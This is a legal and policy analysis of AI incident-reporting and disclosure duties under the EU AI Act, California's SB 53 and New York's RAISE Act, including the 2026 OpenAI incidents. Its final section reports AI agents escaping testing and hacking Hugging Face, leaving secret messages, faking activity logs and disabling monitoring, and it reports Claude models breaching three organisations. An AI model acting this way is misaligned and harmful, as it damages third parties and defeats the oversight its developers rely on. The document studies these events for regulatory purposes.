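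These deadlines depend on the provider noticing the incident and judging it serious. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI formally reported its agents' July attack on the software platform Hugging Face, but not an earlier episode involving the software registry RubyGems, and Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting the duty narrowly. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

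### Signatories and other providers

According to Arab48, the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

A company that doesn't sign the Code of Practice must still meet all its obligations under Articles 53 and 55. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that it may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods, which the Act calls "alternative adequate means of compliance" and the Commission assesses. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that the company compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about what they do.

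A company that signs the Code must still comply with the Act. If it misses a Code deadline, it breaks a commitment, but to fine it, the Commission would have to show that it also breached the Act, for example by reporting an incident with undue delay.

### How a formal request works

Before requesting information, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which can settle the matter informally. If it doesn't, the Commission can use Article 91 to demand the documentation written under Articles 53 and 55 and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission can also send a request on behalf of the panel of independent scientists.

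An information request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. According to Mondaq, it must also warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A lawyer may send the reply, but the company remains fully responsible for its contents.

Commentators differ on what happens when a company does not answer an information request. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can send another request, after which the company risks a fine. Hardwareluxx distinguishes a simple request from one made by formal decision. Mondaq draws that distinction only for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with an Article 91 request and does not mention a second request. The two-step approach therefore looks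 more like enforcement practice than a right that a model provider could insist on.

If a provider's reply to an information request leaves the European Commission unable to assess compliance, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what access it may demand, including the source code, the model's parameters and the access that the provider's employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the Commission's evaluators did. An evaluation lets the Commission check claims about a model's behaviour, but not a reported total for training compute.

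### The requests of 2026

The Commission sent its first binding information requests in late August 2026. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Euractiv reported on 26 August that they had gone out that week, citing Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. She did not name the recipients. Some were developers of the most advanced models, but the Commission left out providers with which it had already been in close dialogue.

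The safety questions covered how companies protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. More than 30 companies received separate requests about copyright.

Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that all the companies had replied to the safety questions by 9 November. Three days earlier, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about how many incidents had occurred, which took place in Europe, which models caused them and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

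Virkkunen told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked a full picture. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she says that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing, and that her officials learned of some cases from the press. Filing deadlines can't make companies report incidents they haven't noticed. She described information requests as the usual first step and said that investigations could follow.

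Several civil society groups want the Commission to go further. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, they point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers report about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including those about compute use and evaluation results.

### Fines require fault, but restrictions do not

Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

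The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently". These words come before the whole list of finable conduct, so they apply to breaking the Act's rules, ignoring a request, supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, disobeying an order to take measures, and refusing access to a model.

The word "incomplete" in Article 101 covers some pure omissions, so a provider can break the article simply by leaving out something that the Commission requested. The American anti-fraud rule in *Macquarie*, by contrast, covers silence only when it makes a statement misleading. A reply that fully answers every question in the Commission's request is not incomplete just because it omits another subject.

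It is less certain whether this part of Article 101 covers information that nobody requested, such as a false Model Report. The clause mentions requests under Article 91 and then, after a comma, the supply of incorrect information, which could cover any filing if read on its own. The narrower reading, limited to requested information, seems better because Article 91 requires requests to warn of these fines. The Commission can avoid the question by formally requesting the same report.

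Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for written observations. It must take account of commitments the provider has made under a code of practice. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Under Article 93, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request that a provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk that an evaluation has shown to be a serious and substantiated concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Unlike the rule on fines, the article does not mention intention or negligence. A provider that made an innocent mistake can therefore escape a fine and still have to take its model off the market, if the model is dangerous enough. A provider that lied about a safe model can be fined but keep selling it after correcting the documentation. According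 to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission regards restriction, withdrawal and recall as measures for extreme cases.

In urgent cases, the Commission can impose interim measures before formal proceedings begin, including a ban on making the model available. The implementing regulation that allows this has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects, regardless of the provider's state of mind.

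### Facebook, WhatsApp and a clearance that survived

The Commission has not yet had to decide in public what to do about a decision about AI that was based on false information. It has faced this question in merger control, where companies need its clearance before completing large acquisitions.

Facebook notified the Commission of its purchase of the messaging service WhatsApp in August 2014. One concern was that Facebook might combine the two companies' user data. Facebook said in the notification, and again in reply to a request for information, that it could not reliably match the two sets of accounts automatically. The Commission cleared the deal that October. In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it might link its users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities.

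The Commission concluded that automatic matching was already technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew this. In May 2017 it fined the company €110 million for two infringements, one in the notification and one in the reply. The Merger Regulation, like Article 101, requires intention or negligence for such a fine, but caps it at 1% of turnover for each infringement. Facebook admitted the infringements and co-operated, and its total fine was about 0.4% of its 2016 revenue.

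The clearance remained in force. Under the regulation, the Commission may revoke a clearance that is "based on incorrect information for which one of the undertakings is responsible", or that a company obtained by deceit. The first ground doesn't require fault, but the decision must have depended on the error. In 2014 the Commission had relied on Facebook's assurance, but had also found that the merger would not harm competition even if the company could match the accounts. The false statement was therefore relevant, but the Commission would have cleared the merger even if the statement had been correct.

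Revocation would also have been awkward nearly three years after the companies merged, though the Commission did not rely on that. Correction is much easier before a decision, as a second case shows. In 2017 General Electric told the Commission that it was not developing an offshore wind turbine more powerful than its existing one. The Commission learned from another company that General Electric was offering customers one twice as powerful. General Electric withdrew its notification and filed a complete one. The Commission then cleared the deal on accurate facts, but still fined the company €52 million in 2019.

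Similarly, the AI rules allow the Commission to reopen proceedings that it closed without fining the provider if its decision "was based on incomplete, incorrect, or misleading information". This wording does not require fault. By analogy with Facebook/WhatsApp, the Commission could fine a provider for a false answer without reopening the case if the answer did not affect the decision to close it. It could also reopen a case because of an innocent error that affected that decision, without imposing a fine.

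There are few other decisions to undo, since the Commission does not clear models for release.

### How close the update duties come to a duty to volunteer

The Act itself mostly requires providers to disclose information on request. A provider must keep its documentation complete and current, but has to send it only when asked. The duty to report serious incidents goes further because it covers facts the Commission may not know about, but it applies only after an incident has occurred.

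Signatories have accepted a further duty, which in effect requires them to volunteer information about systemic risks. A provider that has told the AI Office why its model is acceptably safe must tell the Office if it has reasonable grounds to think that this reasoning has materially failed, even if the Office hasn't asked and no box on the form covers the new fact.

The Model Report is technically a long form, and an update only keeps an earlier answer true, but that answer ("the risks are acceptable, for these reasons") is so broad that almost any important safety finding would bear on it. The stronger limits are practical. The provider decides whether a fact is material and whether it has reasonable grounds for concern, and the people making that decision may have a product to sell. The promise does not cover facts unrelated to systemic risk or facts about a model that is still only in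 testing. A company that never signed the Code of Practice has made no such promise, although the Commission may expect something equivalent as part of the company's alternative means of compliance.

### The miscounted compute and the undisclosed test result

In Problem A, the developer believes its model is below the threshold, so it has not written a Model Report or set up incident reporting. Suppose the Commission requests its technical documentation, which gives the total as 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP instead of the correct 1.15 × 10^25. Because the developer took reasonable care, Article 101 does not allow a fine for the incorrect reply.

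The developer may have trouble proving that care. In Facebook's case the Commission relied on what employees knew, and this developer's engineers knew about the reinforcement-learning stage because they ran it, even if whoever prepared the total was unaware of it. The developer's best answer would be a record of the checks it made and why they failed.

The Commission can still require a provider that made an innocent error to comply with the duties it has missed, and could restrict the model if the overdue evaluations revealed a serious danger. It would be hard to justify withdrawing the model merely because the paperwork was late. If the Commission had closed proceedings because of the wrong figure, it could reopen them. Unlike Facebook's error, this one would have changed the outcome, because the model's classification depended on the figure.

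Article 91 does not expressly require a provider to correct an earlier reply. But once someone discovers that the reply left out a training stage, the provider must update its documentation and notify the Commission that the model has systemic risk. If it fails to do so, it is knowingly breaking the rules and can no longer claim an innocent error.

The answer to Problem B depends on whether the developer has signed the Code. If it has, and the alarming result concerns a systemic risk, the result belongs in the Model Report before release. If the result arrives later and materially undermines the case for accepting the risk, the developer must update the report. In both cases the Model Report covers the result, so the assumption that no form covers it does not hold.

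A developer that hasn't signed must record the result in its documentation, and must act on it if it reveals a systemic risk that needs reducing. Beyond that, it may keep the result private until asked, because a test that went badly but harmed nobody is not a serious incident. Judging by their published topics, the August requests would not necessarily have required a developer to reveal the result, because a company can truthfully describe its security, outside evaluators and monitoring without listing every test it ran. If the Commission instead requested the full documentation under Article 55, a reply without the result would be incomplete, and the developer could be fined for deliberately omitting it.

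## California and New York: safety filings, registration and the good-faith exception

California and New York rely more on publication than the European Commission, which has to request most of the information it wants about a model. The largest developers must publish their safety rules and summaries of their risk assessments on their own websites, and send the state a smaller set of confidential reports. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

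The two laws started out further apart. New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing changes with lawmakers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment became law on 27 March 2026. It replaced the original text with a new one that follows California's, often word for word, and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the thresholds for computing power and revenue now match too. These are the main differences that remain:

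| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovering it | 72 hours from determining that it happened, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did |
| Summaries of risks from in-house use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the state accepts |
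| Registration | None | Compulsory for large developers |
| Maximum penalty for the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| General power to add reporting duties | No | Yes |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | None in the RAISE Act itself |

### The published framework

A large frontier developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the capability levels at which a model could become dangerous, the safeguards that apply at those levels, the use of outside assessors and the protection of unreleased parameters against theft. It must also cover models the company uses in-house, including the risk that one of them evades the company's oversight.

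The two states' wording differs slightly. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* calls for a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. A vague framework is therefore riskier in New York.

Neither state sets a minimum level of safety that the framework must promise. The duty has force because a company that breaks its own published rule also breaks the law. The company can change the rule, and even weaken it, but it must publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. It could therefore work under a new rule for up to a month before outsiders learn of it.

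"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow definition. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
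- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

Bad medical advice from a chatbot falls outside this definition however many people follow it.

### The transparency report

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when or before it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report need only give the developer's website and contact details, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments they made under their framework, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps they took to follow the framework. They can put all this in a system card, the technical document companies already tend to publish with a new model.

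The California and New York laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but neither requires the developer to disclose how much compute it used. The developer does the calculation and decides whether the law covers the model, without having to show its working. By contrast, a provider that notifies the European Commission must report training compute to two significant figures.

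California's legislature seems to have noticed this difficulty. It instructed the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must aim for definitions that "are verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer", according to the text archived by AGORA.

The report is due only on deployment, which means making a model available to a third party for use. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. A company can therefore use a powerful model internally for months without publishing a report on it.

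### Models used only in-house

The quarterly summaries partly fill this gap. An earlier version of SB 53 would have opened developers' assessments of in-house risks to public disclosure, but an amendment replaced this with confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services. New York adopted the same arrangement, and both states exempt the summaries from their public records laws. New York's Department of Financial Services asks for each summary within 30 days of the end of the calendar quarter, according to the National Law Review. On that timetable, a result from 1 January could reach the state as late as 30 April.

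The duty covers a summary of "any assessment", so a developer that hasn't done an assessment has nothing to send. It can't safely avoid assessments altogether, because its framework must describe how it assesses risks from in-house use, and it must follow that framework. But the developer writes the framework and can choose to test every week or once a year.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

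Both states use the same four categories:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, changes them or removes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

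The theft of a model's parameters is therefore reportable under the first category only if someone is hurt as a result. The European Code of Practice treats such a theft as a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories must report within five days. If a model broke into another company's computers and caused only modest damage, its American developer would probably have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer.

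New York's first version covered a much wider range of incidents. According to the National Law Review, these included the theft, escape or inadvertent release of parameters, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorised use of a model. California's legislature also narrowed some categories late in the process to cover only incidents that result in harm.

Deception is the only category that doesn't require harm. The exclusion for tests makes sense, because developers regularly try to provoke deception and would otherwise have to report evaluations that worked as planned. But it covers only tests designed to elicit deception. A developer would still have to report a model that tampered with its monitoring during a test of its hacking skills if the episode also demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk.

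### Fifteen days or 72 hours

The two states also count their reporting deadlines from different events. Suppose that on a Monday morning an engineer finds logs suggesting that a model has disabled part of its monitoring, and an investigation confirms this three weeks later. A California developer could argue that it "discovered" the incident only on confirmation and had another 15 days to report it. In New York, if the logs already supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, the report was due on the Thursday morning after the engineer found them. The National Law Review therefore advises companies to record when they learned the relevant facts and who assessed them.

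In both states, a developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Infobae points out that in New York the developer must still file the 72-hour report.

The states' reporting forms require only the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved in-house use. Both legislatures made amended reports optional, so a developer that learns its first account was incomplete has no express duty to complete it. There is good reason to require corrections, because a company writing such a report within three days will sometimes get the facts wrong.

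### Redactions

Developers may redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

A marked redaction is less likely to mislead than a silent deletion, because readers can see that something is missing. But nobody has to approve the cut, and the redaction rules do not require the developer to give the state the full version. "Trade secrets" could cover a lot of information about how a model works. The permission to redact applies only to published documents, so a developer cannot use it to remove a result from its confidential quarterly summary.

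### The good-faith exception

Both statutes prohibit frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. They also prohibit large developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented and followed their framework. The ban covers statements outside filings too, so an executive could break it in a newspaper interview.

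Both statutes make an exception if the developer acted in good faith and the statement was also "reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose a company announces that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. If it relied on sound tests and later research shows that they underestimated the model, the exception protects it. If it sincerely believed the claim but nobody had run the relevant tests, the exception does not apply, because the statement was unreasonable. The exception also does not apply if the available evidence supported the claim but the people making it thought it was false.

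The exception thus protects innocent errors but not negligent ones. This is close to the EU rule, under which the European Commission can fine a provider only for intentional or negligent conduct. But the burden of proof may differ. The Commission must prove fault, whereas American courts usually require the party relying on an exception to prove that it applies. Neither state's text specifies who bears the burden. If the records are poor, a developer might avoid a fine in the EU but still lose its case in California or New York.

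Whether a statement is "reasonable" will presumably depend on the time available and the state of the science. A court should forgive more errors in an incident report written overnight than in a system card that took months to prepare.

The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk binds every frontier developer, but both states' main civil penalties apply only to large ones. A well-funded start-up with revenue below $500 million could break the ban without facing this penalty, although it might still be liable under other laws. Private parties cannot sue under these provisions in either state, so enforcement depends on the attorney general.

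### How California and New York rewrote the ban

SB 53 was California's second attempt to regulate frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and convened a group of experts to propose an alternative. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the changes made since the committee first approved the bill. The legislature had added the good-faith exception, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

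The committee attributed these changes to concerns from the bill's opponents, including technology trade associations. It also warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, because the latest amendments appeared only late the previous week. The bill became law on 29 September.

The two concessions reinforce each other. A careless or dishonest developer gets no protection from the exception, but its maximum penalty per violation is only 0.2% of the revenue threshold for large developers. A European provider with a turnover of €500 million could be fined €15 million.

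The New York amendment that dropped "knowingly" and "omissions" from the ban also stopped limiting it to documents produced under the Act. The ban now covers a careless false claim in a press interview, which the original version allowed. But it may no longer cover a developer that deliberately leaves an important fact out of a required document, which the original version prohibited.

### Whether silence can break the ban

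Under the reasoning in *Macquarie*, a pure omission probably falls outside the ban in both states, because the ban requires a "statement". New York's legislators also deleted the word "omissions", and a court could infer that they meant to exclude them. That inference isn't conclusive, because New York replaced the whole article with California's language to align the two laws, and its legislators may never have debated that word.

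Developers can still be liable for omissions under a separate provision. Both states penalise a large developer that fails to publish or transmit a "compliant document". A transparency report without the required summary of results does not comply, even if every sentence in it is true. For the listed subjects, this resembles liability under Section 11(a) of the Securities Act for omitting required facts from a registration statement.

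The good-faith exception applies only to the ban on misleading statements, so a developer that accidentally omits a required summary cannot invoke it. The attorney general might try to avoid the exception by arguing that an honest mistake in a report makes the report non-compliant. A court would probably reject this argument, because it would leave the exception protecting almost nothing that a developer said in its filings. The amount of any penalty depends on the severity of the violation, which gives an innocent developer some protection in either case.

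A company can also create a disclosure duty for itself by writing one into its framework. If it promises in the framework to tell the state about every serious test failure, not reporting one violates the framework and therefore the law.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 came into force, The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, because the company could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

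Fortune reported the dispute that month. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against deception or sabotage by a model at this level, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and internal experts, it said, had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be sure, because the company acknowledged that it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on proxies.

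The good-faith exception covers what a company says, not whether it follows its framework, so it would not settle this argument. A court would have to decide what the framework required. OpenAI wrote the framework and could have clarified any unclear text before the release and published its reasons. A court that accepted ambiguity too readily would reward companies for writing vague promises. But a strict reading would punish a company for classifying a model cautiously, since OpenAI might have avoided the dispute by rating the model lower.

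The complaint came before California's lawsuit against OpenAI, and The Midas Project could not have sued the company under SB 53.

### Registration in New York

New York's ban on operating without a current disclosure statement takes effect on 1 January 2027. A large developer must also pay its share of the cost of the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), the part of the Department of Financial Services that administers the Act. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reported in September that developers would have to register from November, and the registration portal opened that month.

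The disclosure statement identifies the company and its owners, and the statute's list of contents does not include models, computing power or safety. The ownership section is the most detailed. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer must name only owners of at least 50%. DIGIT will publish a list of the developers that have filed, so outsiders can see whether a company is missing.

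Suppose a private developer overlooks a fund that owns 5.2% of it through two subsidiaries. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the penalty of $1,000 a day applies while the developer "fails to correct false information", and the good-faith exception does not cover that penalty. If the days run from the original filing, an error that goes unnoticed for two years would cost the developer $730,000. If a company can "fail to correct" only an error it knows about, the developer might owe nothing. It could argue for this reading from the ordinary meaning of "fails", but the text does not mention knowledge, which supports the harsher reading. DIGIT must hold a hearing before it imposes a penalty, and it may decide not to impose one.

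A large developer must renew its statement every two years, after any material change, and whenever ownership of the model changes.

Enforcement against companies that do not register is less clear. The registration section forbids them to operate but provides only the daily penalty, with no procedure for suspending a model. The Paypers (2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to explain what action the state would take. The penalty clause also refers to a "large frontier model", which the Act does not define. A court would probably take it to mean a large developer's frontier model, but a company could contest a penalty on this ground.

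### New York's power to ask for more, and Illinois's audits

DIGIT can fix some of these omissions. Section 1428 requires the disclosure statement to contain "all the information required by the office", so DIGIT could apparently add a line for training compute to the form. Section 1429 lets it make rules and consider further reporting duties, such as providing information after an incident or sending frameworks directly to the office. Davis Wright Tremaine contrasts this with SB 53, which gives California's agency no comparable general power. The firm also warns that both laws could become targets of the Trump administration's efforts to challenge state AI regulation.

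New rules would still reach only companies that recognise that the law covers them. On 17 November 2026, the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, which might help find covered companies that have not recognised this.

Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, has similar duties but adds independent compliance audits, an idea California abandoned. An auditor with access to a company's records might notice that a published summary leaves out a bad result. Finding an error in a compute total would depend on whether the audit checks how models are classified, as well as compliance for models already classified.

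### A missing total and a withheld result

In Problem A, the developer puts its total at 9 × 10^25 operations when the true figure is 1.15 × 10^26. Suppose it has revenue above $500 million and no other frontier model. It has failed to publish a framework and a transparency report, and in New York it has also failed to register. It has not filed a false figure in either state, because neither statute requires it to file a figure.

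The good-faith exception does not cover any of these failures. California could seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York could seek similar penalties, plus $1,000 for each day without a disclosure statement. The developer's care should reduce the amounts, since the larger penalties depend on severity and the daily penalty is discretionary, but the developer would still have violated the law. Both states are harsher than the EU, where the Commission could not fine an innocent developer. In practice the sums are small, and the attorney general may see little point in suing over an error that the company corrects quickly.

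If the developer had also told the public that its model was too small to pose a catastrophic risk, the exception would probably apply, because the statement is about catastrophic risk and the developer had sensible checks behind it. Once someone finds the missing stage, the developer can't repeat the claim in good faith. It is unclear whether it must also delete an old web page, because neither law requires a developer to correct earlier statements or defines when a statement that remains online is "made". That uncertainty doesn't extend to the missing documents, which are already overdue.

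A company with another model above the threshold would already have a framework and, in New York, a registration. The main document missing because of the mistake would then be the new model's transparency report. The registration would still be accurate because the statute does not require it to list models.

For Problem B, the answer depends on the developer's size, the subject of the alarming result and when the developer obtained it. A large developer that obtained the result in a catastrophic-risk assessment under its framework must summarise it in the transparency report by the time it releases the model. If the assessment concerned in-house use, the developer must send the state a summary with its next quarterly filing. In both cases the duty to answer already covers the result, although the example assumes otherwise.

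The developer does not have to disclose a result in several other situations. A smaller company only has to publish the basic report, which does not cover tests. A large developer must also publish summaries, but these do not have to include results unrelated to catastrophic risk. If a result arrives after release, from a test that was not part of any required assessment, the developer does not have to revise a report that was accurate when published. A European company that signed the Code of Practice would have to update its Model Report if the result materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. Neither California nor New York imposes such a general duty.

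Although a developer has no duty to volunteer the result, California protects some employees who disclose it. A developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they warn the attorney general or a federal authority. These employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53.

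## The OpenAI incidents of 2026: what was disclosed, to whom and when

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little or no supervision, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California's SB 53 had been in force for six months, but a state official said its reporting rules did not cover the attack. The public learned of this and several other intrusions from OpenAI, the victims, outside researchers and the press, after delays ranging from days to months.

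### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, KQED reports, and made it public on 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes the announcement at length. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models involved and said that a more capable unreleased model had also taken part. It also said that for the test it had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks.

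OpenAI called these findings preliminary, and more came out over the next five weeks. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) cites a Reuters report of 29 July that an agent had also compromised a customer of a second company, Modal. In August OpenAI employees told a security conference that the models had collaborated through message boards (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as an independent report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents had used a message board and about 700 had gone on to attack Hugging Face, according to California's later complaint, as reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (Headwaters Wire, 2026).

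OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly one day after identifying its agents, faster than New York's 72-hour rule will require. But identifying them had taken a week, and Mission Local reports that, by OpenAI's own account, agents had gained unauthorised internet access earlier, between June and July. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of the escape in the weeks before the attack. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that OpenAI has admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Reporting deadlines that start on discovery put little pressure on a company that doesn't monitor its agents closely.

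### Government websites in Australia and the United States

OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's summary of California's complaint in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a separate lawsuit by four advocacy groups against five AI companies, describes the target as a government healthcare database. It cites BBC News and New York Times reports from 23 September, at least 85 days after the access.

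In the same week, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had visited websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, which it had discovered while reviewing its models' behaviour. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* says the agents "interacted in unexpected ways" with the sites, while an Associated Press headline from September said they had "probed" them. Neither description makes clear how serious the activity was.

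OpenAI changed its disclosure policy on 16 September, when it published a framework in which it promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can rewrite it.

Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Its Claude models had broken out of their test environments and infiltrated three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Anadolu Agency reported that month that the tests dated back to April.

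| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July (the intrusion); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 8 days until OpenAI's announcement |
| OpenAI's models access Australian government data | June | By 23 September | About 3 to 4 months |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | April onwards | 30 July | Up to 4 months |

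These delays are measured from the date of the event, so a company that found an old intrusion in its logs and reported it the next day would still show a long delay. The figures therefore reflect poor monitoring as well as reluctance to disclose. Reuters also reports that AI companies disclosed some breakouts only after independent researchers had discovered them.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that Meta also disclosed a breakout within days of OpenAI's announcement. The timing suggests that the announcement led rivals to search their records or publish what they had already found.

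### Whether SB 53 required a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Mission Local. His position has considerable support in the law's text, since three of the four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm and the attack is not known to have injured anyone.

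The remaining category, deception that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring, could still apply. Mission Local reported that the agents in the attack left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception would not obviously apply, because OpenAI was testing the models' ability to hack.

It is harder to establish that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack came nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Still, the category concerns what the deception demonstrates about future risk, and hundreds of agents hacking a company and falsifying their logs is some evidence that a later group could do much worse. OpenAI could reply that agents pursuing a high test score were not trying to deceive it, and that a breach of one platform demonstrates little about mass casualties.

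The case for a report is therefore stronger than Snow's remark suggests, though far from certain. He spoke 16 days before METR published its findings. If OpenAI learned of the false logs only during the investigation, it could have "discovered" a reportable incident well after the attack, and the 15 days to report it would have started then.

A later finding fits this category more closely. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Here too, the state would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

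No public source shows whether OpenAI filed a report with the Office of Emergency Services anyway. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the office publishes only an annual summary with the companies' names removed, as *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company filed confidentially or decided it had nothing to file.

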